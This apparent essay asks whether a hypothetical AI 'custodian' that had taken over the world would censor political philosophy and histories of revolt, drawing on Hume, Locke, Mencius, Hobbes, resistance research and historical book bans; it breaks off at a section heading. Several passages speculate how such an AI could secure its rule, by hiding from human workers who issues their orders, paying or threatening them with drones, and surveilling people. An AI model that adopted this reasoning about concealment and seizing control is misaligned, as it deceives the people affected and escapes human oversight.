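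The end of the Qin dynasty shows how much can depend on the people closest to a ruler. When the First Emperor died, Li Si and the eunuch Zhao Gao concealed that he had chosen Fusu as his successor, tricked Fusu into killing himself and put a different prince on the throne. Zhao Gao then accused Li Si of treason and had him executed in 208 BC, while the revolts were spreading. Neither man needed forbidden books to learn how to do this, and their positions already gave them the power to act.

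Modern research supports the claim that rulers depend on obedience. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to change a regime, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The study also recorded whether the security forces defected, defined as a large-scale breakdown in carrying out the government's orders. When governments used violence against a campaign, defections more than quadrupled its chance of success.

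This finding has limits. Soldiers may abandon a government because it is already losing, and the data cannot show which came first because they describe each campaign only in the year it peaked. The researchers call their causal claims tentative and acknowledge that they probably missed nonviolent campaigns that governments crushed at the start. The study also does not measure the effect of ideas on soldiers. The researchers expected nonviolent methods to win over more of the security forces than violent ones did, but found no significant effect. Their results suggest that it matters whether soldiers obey, but do not explain why soldiers stop obeying.

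Governments need the cooperation of other people as well as soldiers. In an interview with Harvard's Belfer Center, Chenoweth credited Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent action, with the idea that rulers rely entirely on the cooperation of people in several "pillars of support". Chenoweth's essay *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (Dawson College, 2017) gives the example of transport workers who withdrew their cooperation during the California farm workers' movement. In the same essay, Chenoweth warns against crediting the crowds too quickly when part of a regime turns on the rest, as happened in Egypt.

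Caplan thinks that the minds of top officials matter most. In his chapter, he points out that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions to death, and that conditions were comparatively good when reform began. After Stalin, the Soviet government could keep a whole nation afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, but it could not stop its own senior officials from seeing that the non-totalitarian world was richer and happier. As a result, Caplan writes, officials at the highest levels "lost faith in their own system", and they let a reformer, Mikhail Gorbachev, take charge. Caplan (2010) later blamed the fall of the Soviet Union on "half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev" and claimed that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have killed a few million people and stayed in power.

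Stephen Kotkin's history of the Soviet collapse, *Armageddon Averted*, offers a different reading of Gorbachev. According to a review on the blog The Worthy House, Kotkin thinks Gorbachev's generation intended its reforms only to strengthen communism. If so, these officials still believed in communism but misjudged what reform would do. Caplan says Gorbachev's full intentions are still unclear. On either account, the beliefs of the people at the top were decisive, and ordinary citizens' views became important once those leaders relaxed their control.

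### A ruler that nobody has to obey

Hume's argument starts from the premise that the governed are stronger than those who govern them. This would no longer be true under a custodian with enough machine soldiers. The custodian could drive its subjects against their will, as Hume's sultan could, and its guards would be machines it had built.

De la Boétie's questions would also have easy answers. The custodian would watch its subjects through cameras instead of relying on them to spy on each other, and, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, people could not harm it by refusing to work.

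Caplan quotes a passage from George Orwell's *1984* that lists four ways a ruling group can fall. Outsiders may conquer it, it may govern so badly that the masses revolt, it may allow a strong and discontented middle group to form, or it may lose its confidence and will to govern. A mature custodian would have no outsiders to worry about, except perhaps an alien civilisation. The masses could revolt but could not win. There would be no middle group of humans, because machines would do the work of generals and administrators. The remaining danger, loss of will, would depend on what the AIs believed. A custodian might reasonably worry about arguments that could change what its own AIs wanted, but this would not be a reason to worry about what humans believe about politics.

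The figures on resistance campaigns are less relevant for the same reason. Stephan and Chenoweth found that defections helped campaigns succeed, and that campaigns with a foreign state's support were more than three times as likely to succeed against a repressive government. People in custody would have neither advantage. Some campaigns in the data succeeded without them, but they faced governments that still needed workers, taxpayers or at least a functioning economy.

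A custodian might depend on humans in one unusual way, because it wants something from their survival, whether that is their welfare or a future trade. People could threaten to take this away by refusing to eat or have children. De la Boétie's advice would then regain some force, and a custodian might fear a book that encouraged a mass hunger strike. It could respond by feeding people against their will or raising children itself. This would spoil part of what it was trying to keep if it wanted humans to live well, but might not matter to it if it only needed a living population to show a buyer. The threat would also be extremely hard to carry out, since people would harm themselves and their families first.

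An AI that did not need people's obedience would have less reason to censor them, but censorship would also do it less harm than it does human rulers. Caplan observes that people under totalitarian governments are afraid to pass on bad news, because warning of a coming disaster can look like disloyalty. He thinks this helps explain why Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI with its own sensors would not need frightened subordinates to tell it the truth, and it would not fall behind its neighbours if its people stopped thinking. Caplan argues that a totalitarian world government could stagnate safely, and that stagnation might even make it more secure, since "avoid all change" is a far easier rule to follow than avoiding only the dangerous changes.

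An AI would have less need than human officials do to ban whole subjects. A censor who has to judge ten thousand manuscripts may do so to save time, as Li Si did with the philosophical schools. An AI could read every manuscript closely and remove only the two pages it disliked. It could therefore be more tolerant than a human censor, though it could also enforce any ban it chose more thoroughly.

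A custodian might also censor without having the reasons human rulers had, though nobody can say how likely this is. A system trained on human writing would have learned a great deal about tyrants and might imitate them. This would be poor strategy, but Levin doubts that AIs will always calculate carefully and expects some of them to behave this way. The historical record would then predict the custodian's behaviour because the custodian had copied that behaviour from it.

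The record of human rulers banning ideas is weaker evidence than it appears about what a custodian that does calculate would do. Li Si, the shoguns, the Soviet leaders and the governments that banned histories of particular revolts all needed the obedience of people who could read. Their bans show that ideas can endanger a ruler who depends on such people, but they tell us little about a ruler whose guards cannot be persuaded by human books. Immanuel Kant thought that even a human ruler could safely let people argue if his army was strong enough. A very cautious custodian might still ban ideas to make attempts at revolt rarer, but that argument depends on the custodian's caution, and the number of books that human rulers have burned adds little support to it.

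### While the custodian still needs people

This difference between an AI and a human ruler would be much smaller at first. An AI could seize power before it had enough robots to run the world. It would then need people to operate power stations, mine metals, repair machines and drive lorries, and it might also need human police or soldiers. Hume's argument would apply to it almost as fully as to a Roman emperor. If the people who kept its computers running walked out together, they might shut it down.

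A custodian in this position would have good reason to control what its helpers believed. It would not have to control everyone, since Hume's distinction between subjects and guards would still hold. The staff of a few chip factories and power grids would matter far more to it than a village that supplied nothing it needed. It could also tolerate a few refusals, but it would be hurt if people stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, which is what Stephan and Chenoweth counted as a defection.

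At this stage, the AI would probably most fear its human helpers learning who was really giving their orders, more than their reading political philosophy. An engineer who believes she works for an ordinary company, or for her own government, has no reason to refuse an order to repair a cooling system. She might have one if she knew where the order came from. The AI could hide that fact without removing any books from libraries. Philosophy and history would become more important once the helpers knew the truth and had to decide whether to keep working.

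Even then, the custodian would have alternatives to censorship. It could pay its helpers extremely well. Hume thought the hope of rewards could never create a ruler's authority over a whole people, but he accepted that it could strengthen a ruler's hold on particular persons, and there might be only a few helpers. The custodian could also threaten them. Hume thought fear could not support a ruler by itself because one man is weak, but even a modest number of armed drones would make an AI much stronger than one man. Adding drones would also gradually reduce the number of people whose opinions the AI had to worry about.

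Human helpers might also want censorship for their own sake. De la Boétie noticed that people usually blame a tyrant's favourites for their suffering, and seldom the tyrant. They curse the favourites in life and attack them in books after death. Humans who governed a city for an AI custodian would face the same blame. A history of collaborators in past occupations could frighten the mayor even if it didn't trouble the custodian. If the custodian cared only about dangerous technology and left local affairs to such officials, they could censor books for the same reasons human rulers always have.

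Nobody knows how long this period would last, but it would depend mainly on how fast the custodian could build robots and the factories to make them. If human companies had already automated most work before the AI took over, the period might be very short. Once the custodian no longer needed human help, the case for controlling its helpers' beliefs would disappear. An AI that regularly reconsidered its policies would then have reason to lift the bans, unless it had come to value them for another reason. But it would gain little by lifting them, and people who discovered how much it had hidden might be angrier than if it had never hidden anything.

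What people could recover would depend on what the custodian had kept. The Qin court preserved some of the forbidden works in its archives. If the histories of the conquered states were among them, they probably burned with the palace.

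## Political philosophy that justifies resistance

Some of the philosophers whose writings Li Si wanted to burn thought that a bad king could rightly lose his throne. They held a doctrine of resistance, a claim about who may disobey or remove a ruler, when, and on what grounds. De la Boétie's advice to stop serving the tyrant, by contrast, was mainly about how to bring a ruler down. Whether a custodian should fear doctrines of resistance depends on what they imply about its own rule, and on whether people need a doctrine before they revolt.

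### Locke on consent and trust

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people set up governments to protect their lives, liberties and property, and that rulers hold their power in trust for that purpose. Rulers who try to seize people's property or bring them under arbitrary power break the trust and put themselves in a state of war with the people. Their power then returns to the people, who may set up a new government. Locke thought the people must judge for themselves whether a ruler has broken the trust, just as anyone who appoints a deputy judges the deputy's work. If no court on earth can settle the quarrel, the injured side has to decide whether to fight, which Locke called an appeal to heaven.

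Most of this concerns rulers who once had the people's trust, which a custodian never would have had. Locke says that anyone who makes laws without the people's appointment makes them "without authority", and nobody has to obey. In an earlier chapter he argues that winning an unjust war gives a conqueror no right to obedience, even from the grandchildren of the people he conquered. On this view a custodian would be a usurper from its first day, and governing well for a long time would not change that. People could still consent to its rule, but only if they were free to refuse, and it is hard to see how they could be while it held all the power.

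Locke also claimed that people have a right to prevent tyranny before it is complete. He wrote that telling people they may act like free men once their chains are on is "rather mockery than relief". People in an AI's custody would already be in that position. They would keep their right to resist, but Locke, like Aristotle, did not expect many people to resist when they could not succeed.

Some of Locke's opponents said that his doctrine endangered peace. He replied that the peace they wanted was like the peace in the cave of Polyphemus, the giant in the *Odyssey* who eats his captives, and he imagined Ulysses telling his companions to sit quietly and wait their turn. In the poem, Ulysses gets the giant drunk and blinds him with a stake. Because the escape depended on a weapon, an AI custodian that read the story might reasonably decide to ban weapons before it banned Locke's writing.

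### Mencius on removing a tyrant

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC who advised several Chinese kings, held that a king who behaves badly enough is no longer a king. One king, thinking of the fall of an ancient tyrant, asked him whether a minister may kill his lord. Mencius replied that a ruler who pillages humanity and righteousness is merely "one man", as Goldin (2023) translates it in *Mencius in the Han Dynasty*. He said he had heard of people punishing that one man, but not of their assassinating their lord.

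Many modern scholars find a popular right of rebellion in this passage. Tiwald (2008), in *A Right of Rebellion in the Mengzi?*, argues that Mencius gave ordinary people much less. When an official asked whether his state could attack neighbouring Yan, Mencius said yes. He later explained that only "Heaven's Delegated Official" could rightly do so, just as a murderer may deserve death but only the proper officer may execute him. This official must already belong to the ruling class, perhaps as a member of the royal house or a popular prince from a neighbouring state. Ordinary people may withhold their love and refuse to die for their leaders, but they may not start a revolt on their own judgement. *Rethinking Confucian Sovereignty*, a post on the blog Warp, Weft, and Way, compares ordinary people to thermometers that measure the quality of rule. Tao (2026), in *Shuwu's Tragedy*, reports that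 a range of scholars now support Tiwald's reading.

A custodian might do fairly well by Mencius's standard. According to Tiwald, Mencius thought rulers justified their position by sustaining the people's basic welfare and moral education, so contented subjects would count in the custodian's favour. The takeover would count against it because Mencius also cared about proper appointment, though he defended two kings who had taken power by force. If the custodian ruled badly, it would be hard to find anyone entitled to remove it, because no human would belong to its ruling class and no neighbouring state would exist to send a prince. The only qualified rebel might be another AI, perhaps one of the custodian's own officials.

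Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, was furious at a passage in Mencius warning that if a ruler treats his subjects as mud and weeds, they will look on him as "a robber and enemy". According to Fuehrer's *State Power and the Confucian Classics*, his scholars produced an edition for the civil service examinations in 1394 that left out about a third of the sections, including those on dethroning a ruler. Liu Sanwu, the scholar in charge, argued that Mencius's advice had been acceptable when China had many states and lords, but that now a single ruler governed everything under heaven. An AI that governed all humans could make this argument more accurately than the Ming, who ruled only China.

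The emperor did not ban the full text, however, and his son restored it to the examinations about two decades later. Some later scholars doubted that the censorship had happened. If it did, restoring the missing sections was a modest test of how dangerous they were. Ming officials then studied the complete Mencius for more than two centuries, and most served their emperors without trying to depose them.

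### The kind master

Locke expected people to put up with a good deal of misgovernment, and Mencius judged a ruler largely by how his subjects fared, so an AI custodian that treated people well would have little to fear from readers of either. Republican philosophers (the term does not refer to a political party) are harder to satisfy, because they hold that a person who lives at a master's mercy is unfree even if the master is kind.

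The philosopher Philip Pettit developed the best-known modern version of the idea. By his definition, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A master who never uses his power still dominates, because he could interfere. Laws can be compatible with freedom only if citizens can effectively contest them.

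Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligent AI. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if we were lucky, computers that got control might keep us as pets. Sparrow argues that making such a machine friendly, the aim of much work on AI risk, would not solve this problem, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. If people are safe only because the AI does not want to harm them, they are still at its mercy.

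Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly AI could ask people what they wanted and then do it. He argues that this would not be enough, because citizens are free only if they can also check a government whose reasons fail to convince them. The ultimate check is their capacity to overthrow it, and a superintelligence would be able to thwart them. A guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone would not be enough either. It would have to be unable to act against human interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit. He also expects people to pander to the AI, much as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them.

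Every custodian fails by this standard because nobody could check its power. It might let people vote, as Finnveden and colleagues suggested, but it could ignore the result. Intellectual freedom would be insecure for the same reason. Even if people had every book ever written about liberty, the custodian could take them away.

Sparrow aims to persuade people not to build such an AI, and he does not say what they should do if they already live under one. His argument shows at most that they would be unfree. Whether they should revolt also depends on their chances of success and on what would happen if they failed. Someone who values freedom very highly might still prefer being unfree but well cared for to dying in a hopeless revolt.

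The republican argument would still be the most awkward one for a well-meaning custodian, because people who objected to its having any power over them would be satisfied only if it gave that power up. The custodian could answer complaints of hunger by feeding people, and Mencius's argument against bad rulers by governing better.

### Hobbes's case for controlling what people read

Thomas Hobbes lived through the English Civil War and thought that books had helped cause it. Chapter 29 of his *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, compares the causes of political collapse to diseases. One cause is seditious doctrines, which he calls a poison, such as the belief that every private person may judge good and evil for himself, even against the law.

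Hobbes then names reading Greek and Roman politics and history as one of the most frequent causes of rebellion against monarchy. Young readers, he says, enjoy the great military exploits and credit them to popular government while overlooking the civil wars. They learn that killing a king is praiseworthy as long as they first call him a tyrant. They also conclude that citizens of a republic are free and that everyone under a monarch is a slave, which is close to the view Pettit and Sparrow defend. Hobbes thought only people who lived under kings believed this, because those who lived under popular governments "find no such matter".

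In *Behemoth*, his later history of the civil war, Hobbes blamed the universities. He wrote that they had been to England as the wooden horse was to the Trojans, a line Brown quotes in *Hobbes and the Treason of the Intellectuals*. Bejan (2010) writes in *Teaching the Leviathan* that Hobbes described preachers and university-educated "democratical gentlemen" spreading false opinions until they had corrupted the people generally.

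Hobbes wanted supervised reading and better teaching, not book burning. In *Leviathan* he objects to people reading the ancient authors in public without "discreet masters" who can take away the venom. Bejan quotes his view that sovereigns have a duty to get the true principles of politics written down and taught in every university. At the end of *Leviathan* he suggests that the universities might usefully teach the book itself.

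Hobbes was a well-placed witness, but he was also recommending his own work as the cure. In the same chapter he blames many other things for the ruin of states, including divided sovereignty, lack of money for war, over-popular generals and envy of richer neighbours. He thought many people had welcomed the English troubles because they hoped to grow as rich as the Dutch by copying their form of government. He does not try to separate the effect of the books from that of these other causes.

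His fear of books also assumes that the powerful depend on what people believe, as Hume later argued. This would not hold for a custodian with machine soldiers.

Hobbes would probably have told people in custody to obey. He ends chapter 29 of *Leviathan* by arguing that when a state's enemies win a final victory and it can no longer protect its subjects, they may seek protection wherever they can find it, and anyone who receives it must support the new protector as long as he is able. If human governments had lost for good and the custodian kept people safe, those people would have to support it by Hobbes's reasoning. Hobbes did allow a man to defend himself against anyone who came to kill him, even his sovereign, but a custodian that did not plan to kill people would still have good reason to keep the book in print.

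### Whether books cause revolutions

Historians have tested claims like Hobbes's most thoroughly on the French Revolution. In *The Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* (1995), Robert Darnton used the records of a Swiss publisher, which smuggled books into France, to find out which illegal works French readers bought. Booksellers ordered irreligious treatises, pornography and scandalous lives of royal mistresses under the trade name "philosophical books". One of the best-selling titles was a novel by Louis-Sébastien Mercier about a man who wakes up in the Paris of 2440 and finds it well governed.

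Abstract political theory seems to have sold less well. Early in the twentieth century, Daniel Mornet searched the catalogues of 500 private libraries from the decades before the Revolution and found only one copy of Rousseau's *Social Contract*. That figure is probably too low, because people selling a library had reason to leave illegal books out of a printed catalogue. Darnton's argument does not depend on Rousseau. He thinks the scandalous books slowly stripped the monarchy of its sacredness by presenting the king's court as depraved and despotic. In his view, they left fewer people willing to defend the monarchy, even though they did not call for revolt.

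Roger Chartier doubted this in *The Cultural Origins of the French Revolution*, which appeared a few years before Darnton's book and partly responded to his earlier work. Buying a book does not show that the reader believed it. People could enjoy a filthy story about the king's mistress and still respect the king, and many nobles who lost everything in the Revolution had owned the same books as its supporters. Chartier suggests that readers may have bought disrespectful books because they had already begun to lose respect. He also thinks the revolutionaries partly invented the Enlightenment as a cause by retrospectively choosing certain dead authors as their intellectual ancestors.

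Sales records cannot settle this disagreement, since they don't show what buyers thought before and after reading. Even if Darnton is right, most of the books that damaged the monarchy did not set out doctrines of resistance. A custodian that took his findings seriously would worry more about gossip than about Locke. But gossip about royal mistresses hurt a king who claimed to be sacred, and it is unclear what would do similar harm to an AI that made no such claim.

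In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), Theda Skocpol compared the revolutions in France, Russia and China and argued that ideas played almost no part in causing them. In each country, she argued, competition with stronger foreign states pushed the government into a crisis it could not resolve. Its army and administration broke down, which allowed peasants whose villages could already organise to rise against their landlords. Revolutionary leaders with theories then fought for control of what was left, and the results seldom matched those theories.

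In *Ideologies and Social Revolutions* (1985), William Sewell largely accepted Skocpol's account of how the French state got into trouble, but denied that bankruptcy explains the changes that followed. On the night of 4 August 1789, the National Assembly voted to abolish feudal privileges, many of which belonged to its own members. Later assemblies replaced the calendar and the system of weights and measures. Sewell argued that people already had two incompatible ways of thinking about society, one based on privilege and the other on natural rights, and that this conflict turned a financial crisis into a revolution.

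Skocpol answered that shared cultural idioms matter more than the ideology of any one group. Three years before Sewell's article, she had conceded more about Iran, where the Shah's army was intact and undefeated when the revolution began. She accepted that Iranians had deliberately made that revolution and that the networks and symbols of Shia Islam had helped them.

Skocpol and Sewell disagree about how much ideas contribute once a state is in crisis, but neither thinks a doctrine alone brings down a healthy state. This weakens the case for banning political philosophy in custody, because a mature custodian would have no foreign rival to exhaust it and no human army that could disintegrate. Iran comes closest to a counterexample because its state looked strong, but its soldiers eventually stopped fighting and strikes by oil workers cut off much of its income. If something did throw the custodian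 into crisis, such as a conflict among its AIs, the ideas people held might matter a great deal.

### Revolt without a theory

Locke thought that oppressed people would rebel whatever anyone taught them. He wrote that "the same will happen" even if their rulers are called sons of Jupiter. He was defending his doctrine against the charge that it would encourage frequent rebellion, so he had a motive to play down its effect, but a good deal of evidence supports him.

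Goldin reports that no surviving text from the Han dynasty cites Mencius's remark about punishing "one man". The court discouraged the subject. When a debate between two courtiers came close to asking whether the founders of earlier dynasties had been usurpers, Emperor Jing stepped in, and scholars afterwards did not dare to discuss it. Fear does not explain all of the silence, because Mencius had a lower reputation then than he gained later, and writers had other ways to excuse a successful usurper. Yet in AD 184 a religious healer named Zhang Jue led an enormous peasant rising, the Yellow Turbans, from which the dynasty never recovered, and his followers do not seem to have needed Mencius's remark to justify it.

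Zhu Yuanzhang had even better reason to know this. Before he became emperor and had passages cut from the *Mencius*, he was a destitute peasant with little schooling. He rose to power through a rebellion whose leaders expected a new Buddha to come.

Rebels often had a doctrine of some kind, but they made it from whatever ideas were at hand. In the English rising of 1381, the preacher John Ball asked who had been the gentleman when Adam dug and Eve spun. He took this argument for equality from the first pages of the Bible, which his rulers also considered holy. Many of the same rebels declared their loyalty to the king and blamed his advisers. In Russia in the 1770s, the Cossack Yemelyan Pugachev raised a huge revolt of Cossacks and serfs by claiming to be Tsar Peter III, who had died about ten years earlier. His followers still accepted monarchy and believed that the real monarch was on their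 side.

A custodian that wanted to remove every text that people could use to justify resistance would have to remove scripture and folk tales as well as Locke. It would also have to deal with legends of good rulers, including any it had encouraged about itself, because people who believed the custodian was kind could attack its local officials in its name.

The anthropologist and political scientist James Scott explains where such ideas come from. He spent about two years in a Malaysian rice village where combine harvesters had taken away much of the poor's paid work. The poor were polite to their richer neighbours in public, but among themselves they called these neighbours stingy and heartless. They also deliberately worked slowly, pilfered and gossiped. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott drew on slavery, serfdom and caste to argue that subordinates everywhere share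 a "hidden transcript", a criticism of the powerful that they express only where the powerful can't hear. He thinks that people who have never known another social order can still imagine their own reversed, with servants giving orders to masters, or imagine a society without masters.

If James C. Scott is right that subordinate groups develop their own criticism of the powerful and share it in private, removing the books only delays ideas of resistance. But these "hidden transcripts", as Scott calls them, usually lead to grumbling and petty theft, and he wrote about them partly because open revolt is so rare. They show that people can reach the ideas unaided, but not that the ideas will make them fight.

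Scott also admits, as an exception, that subordinates might really come to accept their position if a ruler isolated them from each other and watched them so closely that they had nowhere to talk freely. He thought that only a few prisons and thought-reform camps had ever come near this. A custodian could do it everywhere, but watching would not be enough if people learned to ignore its drones. To stop the ideas from forming, it would have to make people afraid to speak or keep them apart, and either would be far more drastic than emptying a library.

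### What a custodian would gain by removing the books

A ban could still be useful to a custodian. People can resent a ruler without any help, but it took philosophers a long time to work out who may judge him, how much abuse people should bear before resisting, and what should replace him. Without books, each generation would have to start again, and a custodian that read every new manuscript could stop anyone from getting very far.

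Political philosophy can encourage revolt by assuring hesitant people that they would be acting justly, but it can also restrain them. Locke tells readers not to rebel over every mistake, and Mencius, on Tiwald's reading, tells ordinary people not to start a rebellion at all. People guided only by their anger don't have this advice. A custodian that removed these works would lose their arguments for patience along with their arguments for resistance, and it might not know in advance which had the larger effect on its subjects.

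A kind custodian might gain more than a cruel one from banning political philosophy that justifies resistance. Scott's villagers and the Chinese peasants had plenty to complain about, so they did not need a philosopher to tell them something was wrong. People who were healthy, rich and mostly left alone would have fewer complaints. If they came to object to the custodian's power itself, they might well get the idea from a republican book. Yet Sparrow thinks that anyone who has been subject to another person's whims, including many women and many employees, already knows what is wrong with it. People raised in comfortable custody would still have parents, and some would have bosses, so they could learn this from experience.

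The ban would also give people a reason to think about their dependence on the custodian. Locke believed that people seldom resist until most of them can see the ruler's intentions. A well-treated population might go for years without noticing its dependence, but it would be much harder to miss if someone looked for a library book about freedom and found that the custodian had removed it.

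## Histories of successful revolts

Someone who agrees with Locke that people may overthrow a tyrant can still think it hopeless to try. Reading about the Haitian Revolution might change her mind, since the people who won it began with far less than their masters had. A custodian that worried about such histories would probably worry most that they lead readers to believe a revolt can succeed.

Readers might also learn, in general terms, how earlier rebels found allies, kept secrets and chose leaders. Much of this, such as how to win over soldiers, would no longer apply under a custodian with no human army.

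Shared names and symbols are easier to overlook. People who honour the same dead hero, even one who lost, can recognise each other by a badge or a song, and a leader who takes the hero's name hardly has to explain what he wants.

### Three texts that rulers removed

Garcilaso de la Vega, the son of a Spanish captain and an Inca noblewoman, published the first part of his *Royal Commentaries of the Incas* in 1609. He described the Inca empire as orderly and humane. In the second part, published after his death, he told how the Spanish executed the last Inca ruler, Túpac Amaru, in the main square of Cuzco in 1572. According to *The Incas and the Renaissance* (2009), the viceroy responsible for the execution had summoned Inca nobles earlier in 1572 to hear a public reading of a history that justified ending their dynasty.

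In 1780 José Gabriel Condorcanqui, a local chief who claimed descent from the executed Inca ruler Túpac Amaru, called himself Túpac Amaru II and led a rising that spread across the southern Andes. He and his followers found a model of good government in Garcilaso's book. The next year the Spanish executed him in the square where the first Túpac Amaru had died, and displayed parts of his body in towns that had supported him. TheCollector's *The Inca Historian Spain Tried to Silence* recounts that the Crown outlawed Garcilaso's books in its colonies after the rising. A royal order of 1782 told officials to gather up copies discreetly, if necessary by having other people buy them, which would have avoided drawing new attention to the book.

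Copies kept circulating in secret. Peru had no other revolt on a similar scale until 1814, but the ban explains little of this, because the Spanish had also killed or exiled much of the rebel leader's family, forbidden Inca dress and plays, and cut back the powers of the hereditary chiefs. They lost Peru in the 1820s, mainly to armies from elsewhere in South America.

In 1807, three years after Haiti became independent, a London printer produced a Bible for enslaved people in the British West Indies. Smithsonian Magazine reports that it was published on behalf of the Society for the Conversion of Negro Slaves, whose missionaries wanted to teach enslaved Africans to read. A curator quoted in Essence's *Abridged 'Slave' Bible Left Out Verses That Could Inspire Rebellion* says it contained 232 of the 1,189 chapters in a standard Protestant Bible. McKillop-Mash explains in *The ‘Slave Bible’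 of 1807* that the text skips from the end of Genesis 45 to Exodus 19. It includes the Ten Commandments but omits the story of the Israelites' escape from slavery in Egypt.

The Museum of the Bible in Washington told visitors that the publishers of the Slave Bible deliberately removed stories that could inspire hope of liberation. The article *The Slave Bible* questions this account, and Little, writing for the History Channel, notes that it isn't clear who directed the cuts. The editors dropped about nine tenths of the Old Testament, much of which has nothing to do with slavery. But a wish for a shorter book doesn't explain very well why they cut the escape from Egypt, one of the best-known stories in the Bible, and resumed the text almost immediately after it.

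Whatever the motive, the edition probably had little effect. Only three copies are known to survive, and enslaved people could hear about Moses from preachers who owned complete Bibles. In 1831 Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon who knew the Bible well, organised a strike in Jamaica that grew into an uprising of tens of thousands.

The missing chapters would suit people in custody better than a history of Haiti, because a stronger power defeats Pharaoh's army for the Israelites. People who had given up hope of overthrowing an AI might still hope for rescue by another AI or by visitors from another star. Garcilaso's readers had a similar hope, because an edition printed in Madrid in 1723 repeated a prophecy that the English would restore the Incas.

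In 1857 Indian soldiers and princes fought the British and lost. The British called the rising a mutiny, but V. D. Savarkar, an Indian nationalist studying in London, called it a war of independence in his 1909 book. Pillai (2019), in *The thwarted promise of 1857*, notes that the government banned the book before it came out. Savarkar replied that if officials had obtained the manuscript, they could have charged him properly, and if they hadn't, they were banning something they had not read.

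Supporters smuggled copies of the banned book into India in boxes with false bottoms and inside the covers of *The Pickwick Papers* and *Don Quixote*, according to Open's *Savarkar the Catalyst*. The Ghadar Party, a group of Indian revolutionaries in North America, published its own edition. In 1915 its members tried to start a new mutiny in the Indian Army, but an informer gave them away and the British stopped most of it before it began. Surveillance of the rebels therefore helped the government more than banning the book had.

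Open's *Rereading Gandhi and Savarkar* reports that the ban on Savarkar's book lasted until May 1946. India became independent the following year, though nobody can say how much the book contributed to that. Gandhi, who led the mass movement against British rule, rejected Savarkar's case for armed revolt, and the government also banned Gandhi's book *Hind Swaraj*.

None of these three texts describes people overthrowing their rulers by force. Garcilaso described a conquered empire, the Israelites escaped with divine help, and the rebels of 1857 lost. The rulers who removed these texts seem to have feared heroes and a shared identity at least as much as proof that revolt works. In 1907 Savarkar organised a party in London for the fiftieth anniversary of the rising. Students wore badges honouring "the Martyrs of 1857", and skirmishes broke out, according to the website South Asian Britain.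 A custodian that followed these rulers' example would have to remove far more than accounts of successful revolts.

### French soldiers who saw a revolution

These bans are evidence of what rulers feared, but the rulers may have been wrong. An accident in the American Revolution provides a better test of whether an earlier revolution influences people.

In 1780 France assembled an army under the Comte de Rochambeau to help the American colonists against Britain. He had 7,683 men ready at Brest but ships for only 5,028, and a British blockade then kept the rest from following. The men who sailed didn't learn where they were going until seven weeks into the voyage, so they could not have joined out of sympathy for the rebels.

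In *Revolutionary Contagion*, Jha and Wilkinson (2016) compared the home districts of the French soldiers who went to America with Rochambeau with those of the soldiers who stayed behind. In 1789, six years after the war, the king asked each district for a list of its grievances. The historian Beatrice Hyslop later picked out the lists she considered most strongly democratic, which came from commoners in about 9.5% of districts. Commoners were 0.58 percentage points more likely to have sent such a list in districts with 10% more Rochambeau veterans. If the same relation holds over a wider range, doubling the number of veterans would raise the chance by about 4 points. Having more soldiers from the regiments that stayed behind made no such difference.

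In districts with 10% more Rochambeau veterans, the chance of a riot or revolt in 1789 was about half a percentage point higher, on a base of 20%. The increase was similar in districts with more soldiers from the regiments that never sailed. Former soldiers seem to have made unrest more likely whether or not they had served in America, while service there changed what people asked for.

Jha and Wilkinson also looked at sales of Enlightenment books, including illegal ones, and found that the books alone had no marked or reliable effect. They conclude that ideas and organising skill work together, and the veterans had both. Someone who only reads about a revolution gets the ideas but little practice in organising.

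Ottinger and Rosenberger (2023), in *The American Contribution to the French Revolution*, studied the same army and question whether taking part in a successful revolution was what influenced the veterans. About 3,000 other French troops came from the Caribbean, fought beside Rochambeau's men at Yorktown, where the British surrendered, and left after about two months. They went home as heroes of a successful revolution, yet their home regions gave the French Revolution no extra support. Rochambeau's men had spent much longer in America, mostly in New England, which was far more equal than France. Ottinger and Rosenberger conclude that the veterans were influenced by seeing this society. Jha and Wilkinson put the Caribbean troops at only about 400, too few to show much either way, but histories of the siege usually give 3,000.

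If Ottinger and Rosenberger are right, a good description of ordinary life in a free country would threaten a custodian more than an account of how its people won their freedom. They also found that the link between veterans and revolts against feudal lords appeared in 1789 but not earlier. The veterans had been home since 1783, but what they had seen made a difference only once the monarchy was in crisis.

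### How one success can change a decision

A simple model shows how reading about one revolt could affect someone's decision to join another. Suppose she joins if the chance of success, multiplied by what she would gain from taking part in a victory, is greater than the cost of joining. Let the gain be 100 and the cost, which is mostly the risk of punishment, be 5. She will then join if she thinks the chance of success is above 5%. (In reality, her decision would also depend on how many other people she expected to join.)

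She thinks there is a 10% chance that rulers like hers are fragile, in which case a revolt succeeds one time in five. If they are solid, a revolt succeeds one time in a hundred. She therefore estimates the chance of success at 2.9% and stays at home.

Then she reads that people in another country have overthrown a ruler of the same kind. Such an overthrow is twenty times more likely if these rulers are fragile than if they are not, so she now thinks there is a 69% chance that they are fragile. Her estimate of the revolt's chance of success rises to 14.1%, and she joins.

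| What she has read | Her estimate of the chance of success | Does she join? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9% | No |
| One failed revolt | 2.6% | No |
| One successful revolt | 14.1% | Yes |
| One successful revolt and nine failures | 5.7% | Yes |
| One successful revolt and ten failures | just under 5% | No |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a surprising event changes someone's mind more than an expected one. She expected revolts to fail, so with these figures it takes ten failures to cancel one success.

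Her reaction depends on how likely she thinks it is that the fallen ruler was the same kind as her own. If she thought there was only a 1% chance of that, reading about the successful revolt would raise her estimate from 2.9% to 3.0%, and she would stay at home.

### Hasty imitation in 1848 and 2011

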